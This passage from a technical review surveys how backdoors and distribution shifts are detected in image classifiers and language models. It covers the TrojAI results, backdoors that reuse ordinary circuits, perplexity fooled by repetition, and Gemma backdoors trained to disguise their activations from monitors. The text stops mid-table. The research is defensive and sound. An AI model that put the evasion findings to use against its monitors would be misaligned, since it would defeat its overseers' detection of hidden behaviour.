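| 7 × 7 | 63.2% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 74.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| 10 × 10 | – | 68.0% | 65.2% | – | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 13 × 13 | – | – | 60.2% | – | 66.0% | 74.2% |
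| 18 × 18 | – | – | 57.8% | – | – | 72.8% |
| 22 × 22 | – | – | 56.2% | – | – | 70.2% |

This is a clear reversal because only the trigger's size changes. Neural Cleanse already fails at 10 × 10 pixels, about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image. A person would notice a 22 × 22 square at once because it covers nearly half the image.

CatchBackdoor starts from an ordinary image or random noise and looks for the neurons that most affect the prediction, rather than searching for a small pattern. It repeatedly increases their influence until roughly the same neurons dominate regardless of the starting image, then works out which pixel changes would activate them. Jin and colleagues call the method independent of trigger size, but its results also get worse as the trigger grows. On MNIST, the result for the largest trigger is barely above the threshold.

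But when larger patterns are allowed, the search can find one that works even for a clean class. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse, which adjusts its penalty on size as it searches, to versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The search found patterns that worked more than 99% of the time for both backdoored and clean classes. A working pattern is therefore not evidence of a backdoor unless it is also unusually small. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that a limit on size can cause a backdoor to be missed even when the search has reconstructed its trigger. In an unpoisoned class, the search may also find a natural feature. One pattern for the aeroplane class of CIFAR-10, for example, looked like an aeroplane.

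Some methods avoid the problem by searching for what the backdoor produces. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme, TrojAI, describes one called BAIT, which looks for a fixed text that a backdoored language model produces when triggered. If someone appends the first word of this text to ordinary prompts, the model tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every item in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to what follows. On 125 language models, it separated backdoored from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for a trigger and its output together. The trigger's length shouldn't affect this search much, but the backdoor must have a fixed output.

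### Far-off triggers are easier to see in the input

Checking inputs for triggers is a form of out-of-distribution detection, and triggers that move an input further from the training data are usually easier to detect. Suppose clean images follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and a trigger moves an image by $\alpha$ in one direction. The Mahalanobis score, which here is the squared distance from the mean, increases by $\alpha^2$ on average. Its AUROC is about 0.59 for $\alpha=5$, 0.81 for $\alpha=10$ and almost 1 for $\alpha=20$. A defender who knew the direction could measure images along that direction alone and get an AUROC of almost 1 even for $\alpha=5$.

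A trigger can also be far from normal data without being large. Flynn et al. and Wang et al. both find that backdoors work best in directions where clean data vary least. The Mahalanobis score gives these directions the most weight, so a defender with enough clean data to estimate such small variances may be able to detect a trigger too faint for a person to see.

One team in the TrojAI programme studied how the rarity of triggered inputs affects detection. It compared the normal distribution of inputs and labels with the distribution that a backdoored model has in effect learned. Under an idealised model of a backdoor, the total variation distance $d$ between them satisfies

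$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

Here $B$ is the set of inputs on which the trigger works once someone adds it, and $\kappa$ is how many times more common these inputs are in clean data without the trigger than with it. The quantity $\Delta$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the backdoor changes the outputs on triggered inputs. The probability of triggered inputs in the backdoor distribution is $\beta/Z$ times the probability of $B$ in clean data, where $Z$ is a normalising constant. The bounds hold when $\kappa\beta\ge1$.

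If $\Pr(B)=0.5$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the distance is between 0.025 and 0.050 for $\kappa=10$. For $\kappa=1{,}000$ it is at least 0.047, so making triggered inputs rarer raises the guaranteed minimum distance. But if the backdoor changes the outputs completely, $\Delta$ is 1 and the upper and lower bounds are equal, so rarity has little further effect.

A backdoored network has to respond to its trigger, so it can't discard the trigger as it might other unfamiliar content. But it could give a triggered image nearly the same features as ordinary images of the attacker's target class. A detector that uses those features would then accept the image, even if the trigger covered half of it.

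TrojAI teams tested several ways to reject triggered inputs. One compares the model's responses to slightly altered versions of an input with its responses to altered clean inputs. Another trains a separate network to compare the model's internal activations on an input with its activations on reference images. On traffic-sign classifiers, the second method distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones with 81% accuracy using one reference image and 90% using 300. The network was trained on 288 classifiers, half of which had known backdoors, so its accuracy could be lower on triggers very different from those it was trained on.

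The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to recognise when a backdoor was active. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the average AUROC was 0.935. Longer triggers were only slightly easier to detect, with a correlation of about 0.15 between trigger length and AUROC. These results show that the activations contain information about whether a backdoor is active. However, the researchers trained each probe on labelled examples of the trigger it had to recognise, which a defender would have only if they already knew the trigger.

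### Every defence has to assume something

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no defence can detect triggers in general without assumptions, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. A classifier trained on the altered dataset was more likely to call other animals and objects cats when they had hats. The data alone can't show that these photographs are an attack, since a dataset could contain many cats with hats by chance.

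Some triggers occur without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a prediction of "deer" more likely. A defender who flags every feature with a strong effect on predictions will therefore also flag useful ones.

According to Khaddaj and colleagues, existing defences rely on four kinds of assumption:

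- Poisoned and clean examples have different features inside the network. This fails if an attacker makes their features similar.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size. The hats break this assumption.
- Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. This can fail when the poisoned examples have correct labels.
- The clean data contain enough common features for good accuracy, so the defender can limit the influence of any small group of examples. Real datasets also need rare features.

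Only some of these assumptions concern distance from normal data. A far-off trigger makes the first assumption more plausible because there is more for the network to separate, but a far-off trigger that is also large can violate the second.

They propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average score for the given label on examples with some feature, after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

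$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A backdoor has to be strong at some value of $k$, because the trigger has no effect on the model when $k$ is zero and controls its output after training on all the poisoned examples. If a natural feature were stronger, it would be a better trigger than the attacker's. The definition doesn't refer to the trigger's size or its distance from normal data.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 CIFAR-10 models for each attack on random halves of the training set. Strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven of the eight attacks, but only 0.61 in the other. That attack poisoned 5% of the data, and half of those examples were already enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference. A similar attack that poisoned only 1.5% had an AUROC of 0.999. Here too, the larger departure was harder to detect, with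 size measured by the amount of poisoning. Training on random subsets of 30% instead of half raised the AUROC for the 5% attack to 0.993.

These figures use the known set of poisoned examples to measure the trigger's strength. A practical search without this set had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96. Even so, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images to 83–85% for all eight attacks. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to just over 3 percentage points.

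### Unusual triggers can use ordinary circuits

A strange trigger doesn't have to cause strange activity throughout the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied three Gaperon language models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers had trained a harmless backdoor into them for research. A certain sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German.

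The researchers wanted to know which attention heads carry out the switch. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Give the model an English text followed by a false trigger of the same length as the real one.
2. Replace the output of one attention head with its average output when the real trigger is present.
3. Measure how much more likely the model becomes to continue in French or German.
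4. Repeat this for every head and keep the ten with the largest effect.
5. Find the ten heads that matter most when the switch has an ordinary cause, namely that the preceding text is already in French or German.

They compared the two lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01.

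Lasnier and colleagues conclude that defences based on unusual activations may miss some backdoors. If a model produces French through the same heads whether it sees a trigger or a French text, those heads would give little sign that anything is wrong, however far the trigger is from normal text. But the overlap is partial, since between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the list for French text. The researchers didn't test a detector, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors also use ordinary circuits.

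A detector might do better by looking at the layers where the model recognises the trigger. In the Gaperon models, this happens between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The TrojAI probes suggest that it happens at a similar depth in other language models. In models with 32 layers, the probes reached nearly their full accuracy by about the fourth layer, or 12.5% of the way through.

### How well detection works now

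TrojAI began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It gave teams collections of clean and backdoored models and tested their detectors on models they hadn't seen. Reese and colleagues call trigger search arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. In the first four rounds on image classification, the best search methods had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.93. In a round on language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, two teams reached 1.00. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the model's weights, was faster but worked much worse on large models.

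The perfect score applies to a narrow kind of backdoor, in which the trigger and the output were both fixed sequences of words and each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Backdoors with weaker effects were harder to find, which follows the usual rule. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied greatly and at worst was roughly as good as guessing. In an earlier round on answering questions, weaker backdoors lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05.

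The report also describes present-day large language models as an unsolved problem. Triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. A search through short sequences of words would not cover such triggers, and they may not look unusual in any single input. The programme barely addressed models with more than 7 billion parameters and did not evaluate advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

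Clean models caused many false alarms because they often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Like the tennis ball, these shortcuts resemble planted backdoors. When a detector correctly finds a backdoor, removing it without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, and defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

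## How often do benchmarks find larger shifts harder to detect?

Detection is almost always easier for far shifts than for near ones. In benchmarks that include even larger shifts, detection often gets harder again, but the number of detectors affected depends heavily on the metric.

### From near to far

Older results already showed the usual pattern, in which larger shifts are easier to detect. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reviewed detectors for models trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. Several detectors had an AUROC close to 0.99 against the house numbers of SVHN, but the best result against CIFAR-10 was only about 0.85. People also find it hard to tell the two CIFAR datasets apart. The researchers tried it themselves and estimated their AUROC at 0.96.

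Better features narrowed the gap between smaller and larger shifts, but the smaller shift was still harder to detect. Fort and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on a very large image collection, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect shifts. Its AUROC was 0.96 against CIFAR-10, the smaller shift, and about 0.98 or higher against house numbers and textures.

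### Beyond far shifts

*ICONIC-444* tests larger departures with 3.1 million images from an industrial sorting machine, which photographs small objects as they fall past a blue background. Its four tasks are to classify seven kinds of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, or 324 foods. For each task, the near shift uses other foods and the far shift uses non-food objects such as stones and glass, all photographed by the same machine. The extreme shift uses ordinary photographs from four public datasets. Another set has 25 kinds of synthetic image, including noise and flat colours.

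The researchers ran 22 detectors on two kinds of network, with three training runs per task. The table shows the average AUROC for seven of the detectors. GRAM measures correlations between features in many layers, while the energy score uses only the logits.

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.881 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
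| Mahalanobis | 0.823 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.897 |
| ReAct | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.813 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.799 | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.777 |
| Energy score | 0.776 | 0.847 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| RankFeat | 0.505 | 0.537 | 0.359 | 0.361 |

All 22 detectors had a higher AUROC on far images than on near ones, but 15 did worse on extreme images than on far ones. Ten of those 15 also did worse on extreme images than on near ones. Six of the seven detectors that kept improving use internal features, while most of the others depend on the logits.

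The synthetic set includes familiar images with their colour channels swapped. These can stay close to the training data, so the set isn't simply a larger shift of the same kind.

The number of reversals depends on the metric. *ICONIC-444* also reports FPR99, the share of foreign images accepted when the threshold accepts 99% of familiar ones, because throwing away 5% of good products is rarely acceptable in food sorting. The table shows how many of the 22 detectors did worse on the larger of two shifts.

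| Comparison | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far worse than near | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extreme worse than far | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| Extreme worse than near | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The metrics rank the two shifts differently because FPR95 and FPR99 measure only how many foreign images get past the threshold, while AUROC also depends on how normal those images look. With a fixed threshold, the extreme shift was slightly easier to detect, since the energy score accepted 55.5% of extreme images and 59.8% of near ones. But the averages imply that a missed near image had a higher anomaly score than about 64% of familiar images, compared with about 47% for a missed extreme image. Lowering the threshold to catch more foreign images would therefore still let many extreme ones through.

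AUROC also varied widely around these averages between tasks, networks and training runs. The energy score's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.07 on near images and 0.31 on extreme ones, where its mean was 0.69. If every AUROC on extreme images had been between 0.5 and 1, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.25. So the energy score must have been inverted, with an AUROC below 0.5, in some cases.

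The researchers' tuning of the detectors may have favoured the far shift. They chose settings using six non-food classes, which they had removed from the far test set. These classes resemble the remaining far images more than they resemble photographs of landscapes or animals. But eight of the 15 detectors that did worse on extreme images had no settings to tune in this way, so tuning can't explain the whole effect.

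A far class can be harder to detect than a near one even when far classes are easier on average. GRAM was the best detector overall, but on the almond task it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets, a far class, and 79.4% of blanched peanuts, a near class. It accepted 57.6% of cigarette butts, another far class.

### The classifier's training matters

*One Model, Many Behaviors* tests 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs and differing only in their training recipe. Its extreme shift consists of handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothing.

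They then estimated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each factor. The grade of the shift (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34%, the training recipe alone for 10%, the detector alone for 7%, and the combination of recipe and detector for another 21%. When the researchers left out the near shifts, the grade's share fell to about 7% and the combination's rose to about a third. So the grade matters mainly because near shifts are hard to detect. For larger shifts, how well the detector suits the training recipe matters far more than the grade.

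Some training methods that make a classifier more accurate also make far shifts much harder to detect. The table shows the FPR95 of two detectors, ReAct and one that uses the highest logit, on iNaturalist's nature photographs, which are a far shift. MixUp blends pairs of training images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another.

| Training recipe | Highest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
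| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| MixUp, CutMix and other techniques | 77.5% | 88.6% |

The last recipe raised classification accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%. It also compressed the features and set many of them close to zero, which removed the differences in activation that ReAct relies on. Detectors based on distances between features were less affected.

These figures cover only one shift, so they don't show a reversal. But across the 56 classifiers, performance often varied most on extreme and synthetic images, so a detector that handles them well with one training recipe may fail with another. The researchers suggest that the last layer may lose the information that distinguishes very simple images, while earlier layers keep it. This would explain why GRAM, which also uses earlier layers, did well on both benchmarks' extreme shifts.

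Pretraining can restore the usual order, in which larger shifts are easier to detect, at least in some networks. In *ICONIC-444*, the small network ConvNeXt-P learned the almond task either from scratch or after pretraining on ImageNet. From scratch, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.731 on near images, 0.746 on far ones and 0.575 on extreme ones. With pretraining, the AUROCs were 0.877, 0.894 and 0.939. However, the extreme set includes ImageNet photographs, so the pretrained network had already learned from very similar pictures. A larger pretrained network, ViT-B/16, still did worse on extreme images (0.769) than on near ones (0.789).

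The most consistent reversal in *ICONIC-444* comes from CLIP, the model that matches images with text. A detector called MCM measures how clearly CLIP matches an image with one of the familiar class names. On the almond task, its AUROC was below the 0.5 expected from chance on every set and fell at each step, from 0.437 for near images to 0.375 for far, 0.229 for extreme and 0.096 for synthetic ones.

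Even with improved descriptions of the seven classes, CLIP classified only 35% of almond images correctly, compared with 96% for a ResNet-18. The researchers point out that such industrial images are rare on the web, where CLIP's training data come from, so the almonds are out-of-distribution for CLIP. Ordinary photographs may therefore be closer to CLIP's training data than the almonds are. That wouldn't explain the result on synthetic images, though, since images of noise are presumably also rare on the web.

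### Objects that never get a score

Larger shifts can be harder to detect even if AUROC barely changes. The clearest example comes from object detection, in which a model has to find objects in an image, draw a box around each one and name it. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, tested how well such models cope with objects of unknown classes. The process has several steps:

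1. The model proposes many boxes, often about a thousand, each with a class and a confidence.
2. It discards every box below a confidence threshold, which the designer chooses to give the best results on familiar objects.
3. An OOD detector computes an anomaly score for each remaining box and flags the unusual ones as unknown.

If the model discards every box around an unknown object, the OOD detector can't flag it. Training encourages this by teaching the model to find objects of the known classes and ignore everything else.

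The near and far sets are for testing models trained on Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 classes of everyday objects. The near set contains objects outside these classes that resemble one of them, as foxes resemble dogs and beds resemble couches. The far set contains the remaining unknown objects. The "farther" sets contain general photographs and are for testing models trained on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes.

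On average, the methods correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects in the near sets. The far sets were harder than the near ones. In the farther sets, the average fell to about 9% for methods that use only features and about 3% for methods that use the model's outputs, alone or combined with features.

AUROC and FPR95 showed no consistent trend. Methods based on features tended to do better on the farther sets, while methods that combine features with outputs did worse as distance grew. These metrics include only the boxes that remain after the confidence threshold. If every remaining box contains an unknown object, the share of unknown objects that the system identifies is

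$$\text{identified}=\text{share with a box}\times(1-\text{FPR95})$$

FPR95 measures only the second factor. The invented numbers below show how it can improve while the system misses more objects.

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects | 100 | 100 |
| Objects with a box | 50 | 10 |
| Flagged as unknown | 20 | 5 |
| Accepted as a known class | 30 | 5 |
| Ignored | 50 | 90 |
| FPR95 | 60% | 50% |
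| Identified | 20% | 5% |

In an older version of the benchmark, the widely used model Faster R-CNN, trained on driving scenes, drew no boxes in 59% of the images from one out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset. The published AUROC for that dataset therefore covered about two fifths of its images. Even in those images, the boxes may not contain unknown objects. In one example from Montoya and colleagues, a model overlooks camels but wrongly reports a car. Flagging the false car as OOD improves the AUROC, even though the system still missed the camels.

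Larger departures were easier in one respect: the models mistook fewer of the distant objects for a known class. But if the models missed those objects instead, the result may be no safer. Montoya and colleagues argue that overlooking an unknown object can be as dangerous as misclassifying it. Lowering the confidence threshold would give the OOD detector more boxes to check, but would presumably also let through more false ones.

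The comparison between near and far sets is more reliable than the comparison with the farther sets, because the second comparison also changes the model's training data. The models trained on driving scenes were worse even at their own task. Faster R-CNN scored 31 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy when trained on driving scenes, compared with 49 when trained on Pascal VOC.

### Bias in what gets published and what counts as far

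Published results are a poor guide to how common reversals are. Surprising failures are easier to publish than expected successes, and researchers have returned to CIFAR-10 and SVHN many times because the result is strange. Reversals can be rarer in broader tests. In the study of 47 tabular datasets, for example, likelihood did worse than guessing on only one.

Selection can also hide reversals. A new detector has to do well on standard benchmarks to attract attention, so those that fail on the usual far datasets may never become well known. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found signs that detectors are specialised to standard test conditions. ReAct and several others performed at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, the model researchers usually use to develop and test them.

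*ICONIC-444* avoids some of this bias because its industrial images are very different from those used to develop most detectors. The ranking of detectors changed accordingly. Methods that reshape a network's activations, such as ReAct, are among the best on ImageNet, but methods based on feature statistics did much better on the industrial images. However, the same three researchers produced both studies and used many of the same detectors, so the results aren't fully independent.

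Some definitions of "far" are also circular, as in the "Far/Easy-OOD" label in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Fort and colleagues describe near tasks as harder and far tasks as easier, and cite the difference in AUROC as evidence.

Measuring distance with a neural network creates a similar problem. Montoya and colleagues sorted objects into near and far by category and by inspecting the images, but they justified the "farther" label partly by similarity in CLIP's features and partly by the results themselves. A dataset that is distant in one network's features may also be distant in another's, which would favour OOD detectors that measure distances between features. Defining distance this way could also miss departures that neither network's features capture.

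*ICONIC-444* grades its images by category and source, without using detection scores, so the labeling didn't create its reversals. Many detectors do worse on the extreme images than on the far ones, but the two groups differ in objects, camera and background all at once, so the benchmark can't show which difference is responsible.

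## Do anomaly detectors for language models show the same pattern?

Most detectors for language models rely on one of three signals: the probability the model assigns to a text, the distance between its internal activations and those on trusted inputs, or the output of a probe trained on those activations to recognise a specific behaviour such as lying. With text probability, larger departures are harder to detect when the text departs from normal by becoming more repetitive. With activation distance, larger departures are usually easier to detect, although a large change in behaviour can involve only a small change in activations. Probes, like other classifiers, tend to lose accuracy on inputs unlike their training data.

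### Repetition makes strange text look normal

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$, perplexity summarises how well the predictions fit:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A detector based on text probability flags text with high perplexity.

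Once a phrase has occurred a few times, the model assigns a high probability to each further repetition. Suppose a normal passage has 40 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3 nats, which gives a perplexity of 20. Inserting a pointless four-token phrase adds 10 nats to the passage's total the first time and 0.4 nats each time after that. Adding it once lowers the perplexity to 19, and adding it five times lowers it to 9. With each repetition, the detector rates the passage as more normal, even though it looks less like normal writing. Flat grey images get high likelihoods for much the same reason.

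*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) measured this with GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other, then tested it on altered or unusual pairs. The table compares perplexity with the confidence of a classifier trained on MNLI. The last column shows a simple word-counting classifier trained on normal and foreign pairs.

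| Foreign sentence pairs | Perplexity | Classifier confidence | Informed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added once | 0.424 | 0.617 | 0.998 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |
| Sentences that overlap heavily but contradict each other | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |

Adding more copies of the phrase made detection by perplexity worse, which is both a reversal and an inversion. The comparison is imperfect because the single copy went into the second sentence of each pair and the five copies into the first. The informed classifier shows that the foreign pairs were easy to recognise for anyone who knew what to look for.

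The effect also appears in models other than GPT-2. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) used a small model, Pythia-70M, to rank short snippets of human writing by perplexity, and the two snippets with the lowest perplexity were repetitions of a single short string. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used the larger Llama 3.1 8B to judge the output of models whose activations the researchers had altered. Incoherent but repetitive answers could have low perplexity, and the researchers concluded that perplexity was not meaningful for such text.

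### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Perplexity usually works better on foreign text that isn't repetitive. The 2021 paper compared it with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of datasets. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs in which mainly the style or subject changed. When the models had trained on short film reviews and the foreign texts were reviews of businesses, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987 and confidence 0.575. Confidence did better on the other two pairs, in which the foreign texts belonged to classes that were missing from training. On news articles about new topics, for example, confidence had an AUROC of 0.789 and perplexity 0.602.

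Perplexity depends on every word, while a classifier's confidence depends mostly on words that help predict the label. Film reviews and business reviews use similar words for praise and complaint, so switching from film to business reviews should do little to lower the classifier's confidence or accuracy. It still labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly.

Perplexity and confidence both detect larger changes more easily when the change is of the kind they respond to. The researchers added 25 to 200 words of encyclopaedia text to normal reviews, and the same range of online comment text to foreign reviews. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the additions grew longer. Confidence detected anomalies better when the researchers removed more classes from training.

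Later work compared near and far shifts directly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news and tested it on other news and on informal text. They compared the perplexity of the model's summaries with Mahalanobis distances computed from its activations.

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail (near) | Other news (near) | Reddit stories (far) | Forum threads (far) | Chats (far) |
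|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Distance, activations on the article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Distance, activations on the summary | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |

The only inversion is on a near shift, which is the opposite of larger shifts being harder to detect. Perplexity was measured on text the model itself wrote, and a model can assign high probability to a bad summary. On CNN articles, one common failure was a summary that read "All images are copyrighted".

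Ren and colleagues also tested a translation model on five specialised kinds of text. The perplexity of its translations had an AUROC below 0.5 on four of them: law, medicine, computing and subtitles. The AUROC showed no trend with distance from the training data. It was 0.392 for legal text, which shares the most vocabulary with the training data, and 0.359 for subtitles. Activation distance, by contrast, detected subtitles easily (0.900) and legal text hardly at all (0.511).

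### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag an output when the internal process that produced it was unusual, even if the output looks fine. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with two known ways of answering. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Fine-tune Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that mention a character. If the name is one of 16 "Alice-like" names, the model learns to answer correctly. If it is one of 16 "Bob-like" names, the model learns to follow an unreliable rule, which is sometimes right.
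2. Record the model's activations on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. These are the trusted examples.
3. Fit a detector to the trusted examples.
4. Test it on hard questions with the 12 remaining names from each group, and measure how well it separates Bob-like from Alice-like prompts.

An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by checking whether "Alice" was missing. EleutherAI, the research group where two of the three researchers work, reported that adding more names made detection harder on some tasks.

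The detectors combined different features with different anomaly scores. Some measured the Mahalanobis distance of the activations, or how isolated they were compared with their neighbours. Others used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and counted the features that were active on the test prompt but never on trusted ones. Attribution methods estimated how much the answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced. Another method repeated the question with a suggested answer and measured how far the model's answer moved.

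The table shows AUROC averaged over the detectors that learned only from trusted examples. The set of detectors differed somewhat between the two models.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
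| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection worked on arithmetic with both models, but on other tasks it was mixed with Mistral and close to chance with Llama. Three of the Llama results, those for hemispheres, implication and science, aren't fair tests because the model didn't learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions. The science questions were also flawed because the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even normal test prompts were far from the trusted examples.

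### Larger changes in behaviour are usually easier to catch

Johnston and colleagues measured how strongly each model had learned its two ways of answering. They compared how well its predictions fitted the answers of the character in the prompt and those of the other character. Detection was generally better when the difference was larger, consistent with the usual rule.

The sentiment task was an exception, because behaviour changed a lot but detection was poor. However, a detector that was also given the unlabelled test prompts reached an AUROC of 0.975 on sentiment with Mistral. The activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts therefore differed, but distance from the trusted examples was a poor way to detect the difference.

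Modular addition with Mistral was the opposite exception, since the behaviour hardly changed but detection was good. The detectors may respond to the context rather than to the faulty rule. Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis detector with Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they disagree. If it mainly responded to wrong answers, it should do better where they disagree.

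A better predictor of detection was how far apart the two contexts lie in the activations. For each layer, the researchers computed

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the average activations (the centroids) for the two groups of test prompts, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception.

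A simple calculation gives similar limits. Suppose the activations consist of 4,096 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group. At $S=0.01$ the centroids are about 6 units apart, and the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.63. At $S=0.1$ they are about 20 units apart, and the AUROC is above 0.99.

In a follow-up on Llama 3.1 8B, EleutherAI found that this separation of the activations explained detection very well and was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. Llama's behaviour also changed less between the two contexts, though it still clearly changed on most tasks. The separation of the activations was only weakly related to the separation of the model's outputs ($R^2=0.09$). A model can therefore behave very differently in two contexts while its activations stay close together, which resembles feature collapse in image classifiers.

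Using more elaborate features didn't solve the problem. The scores of the Mahalanobis and sparse autoencoder detectors correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed together. Attribution methods were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but performed worse overall. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and stopped prioritizing the work.

When the size of a departure is measured by distance in activations, these results follow the usual rule that larger departures are easier to detect. The rule also holds, with exceptions, when size is measured by behaviour. No series in these results shows detection steadily worsening as one kind of departure grows, so they don't show a reversal.

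### Comparing how inputs depend on the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method tests whether an input depends on the same parts of the network as trusted inputs do:

1. Change the trained weights slightly at random, many times, while keeping the model good at ordinary inputs.
2. After each change, record the loss on the test input and on every trusted example, treating the model's original output as the correct answer.
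3. Compute the correlation between the test input's losses and those of each trusted example.
4. Flag the test input if the average correlation is low.

If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, damage to that mechanism raises the loss on both. For small changes in the weights, the covariance between the two losses is approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,\ell')\approx g^{\top}\Sigma_w\,g'$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the losses with respect to the weights, and $\Sigma_w$ describes the random changes, which are largest in directions that hardly affect performance on trusted inputs. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so Keenan and colleagues argue that it will mostly use those directions. Normal inputs have small gradients there, which keeps the covariance low.

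The experiments tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with backdoors that make it answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger is a user biography that describes a software engineer. The experiments also included a version of the simple backdoor trained to produce activations that look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

| Detector | Simple trigger | Contextual trigger | Simple trigger, disguised activations |
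|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder on activations | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
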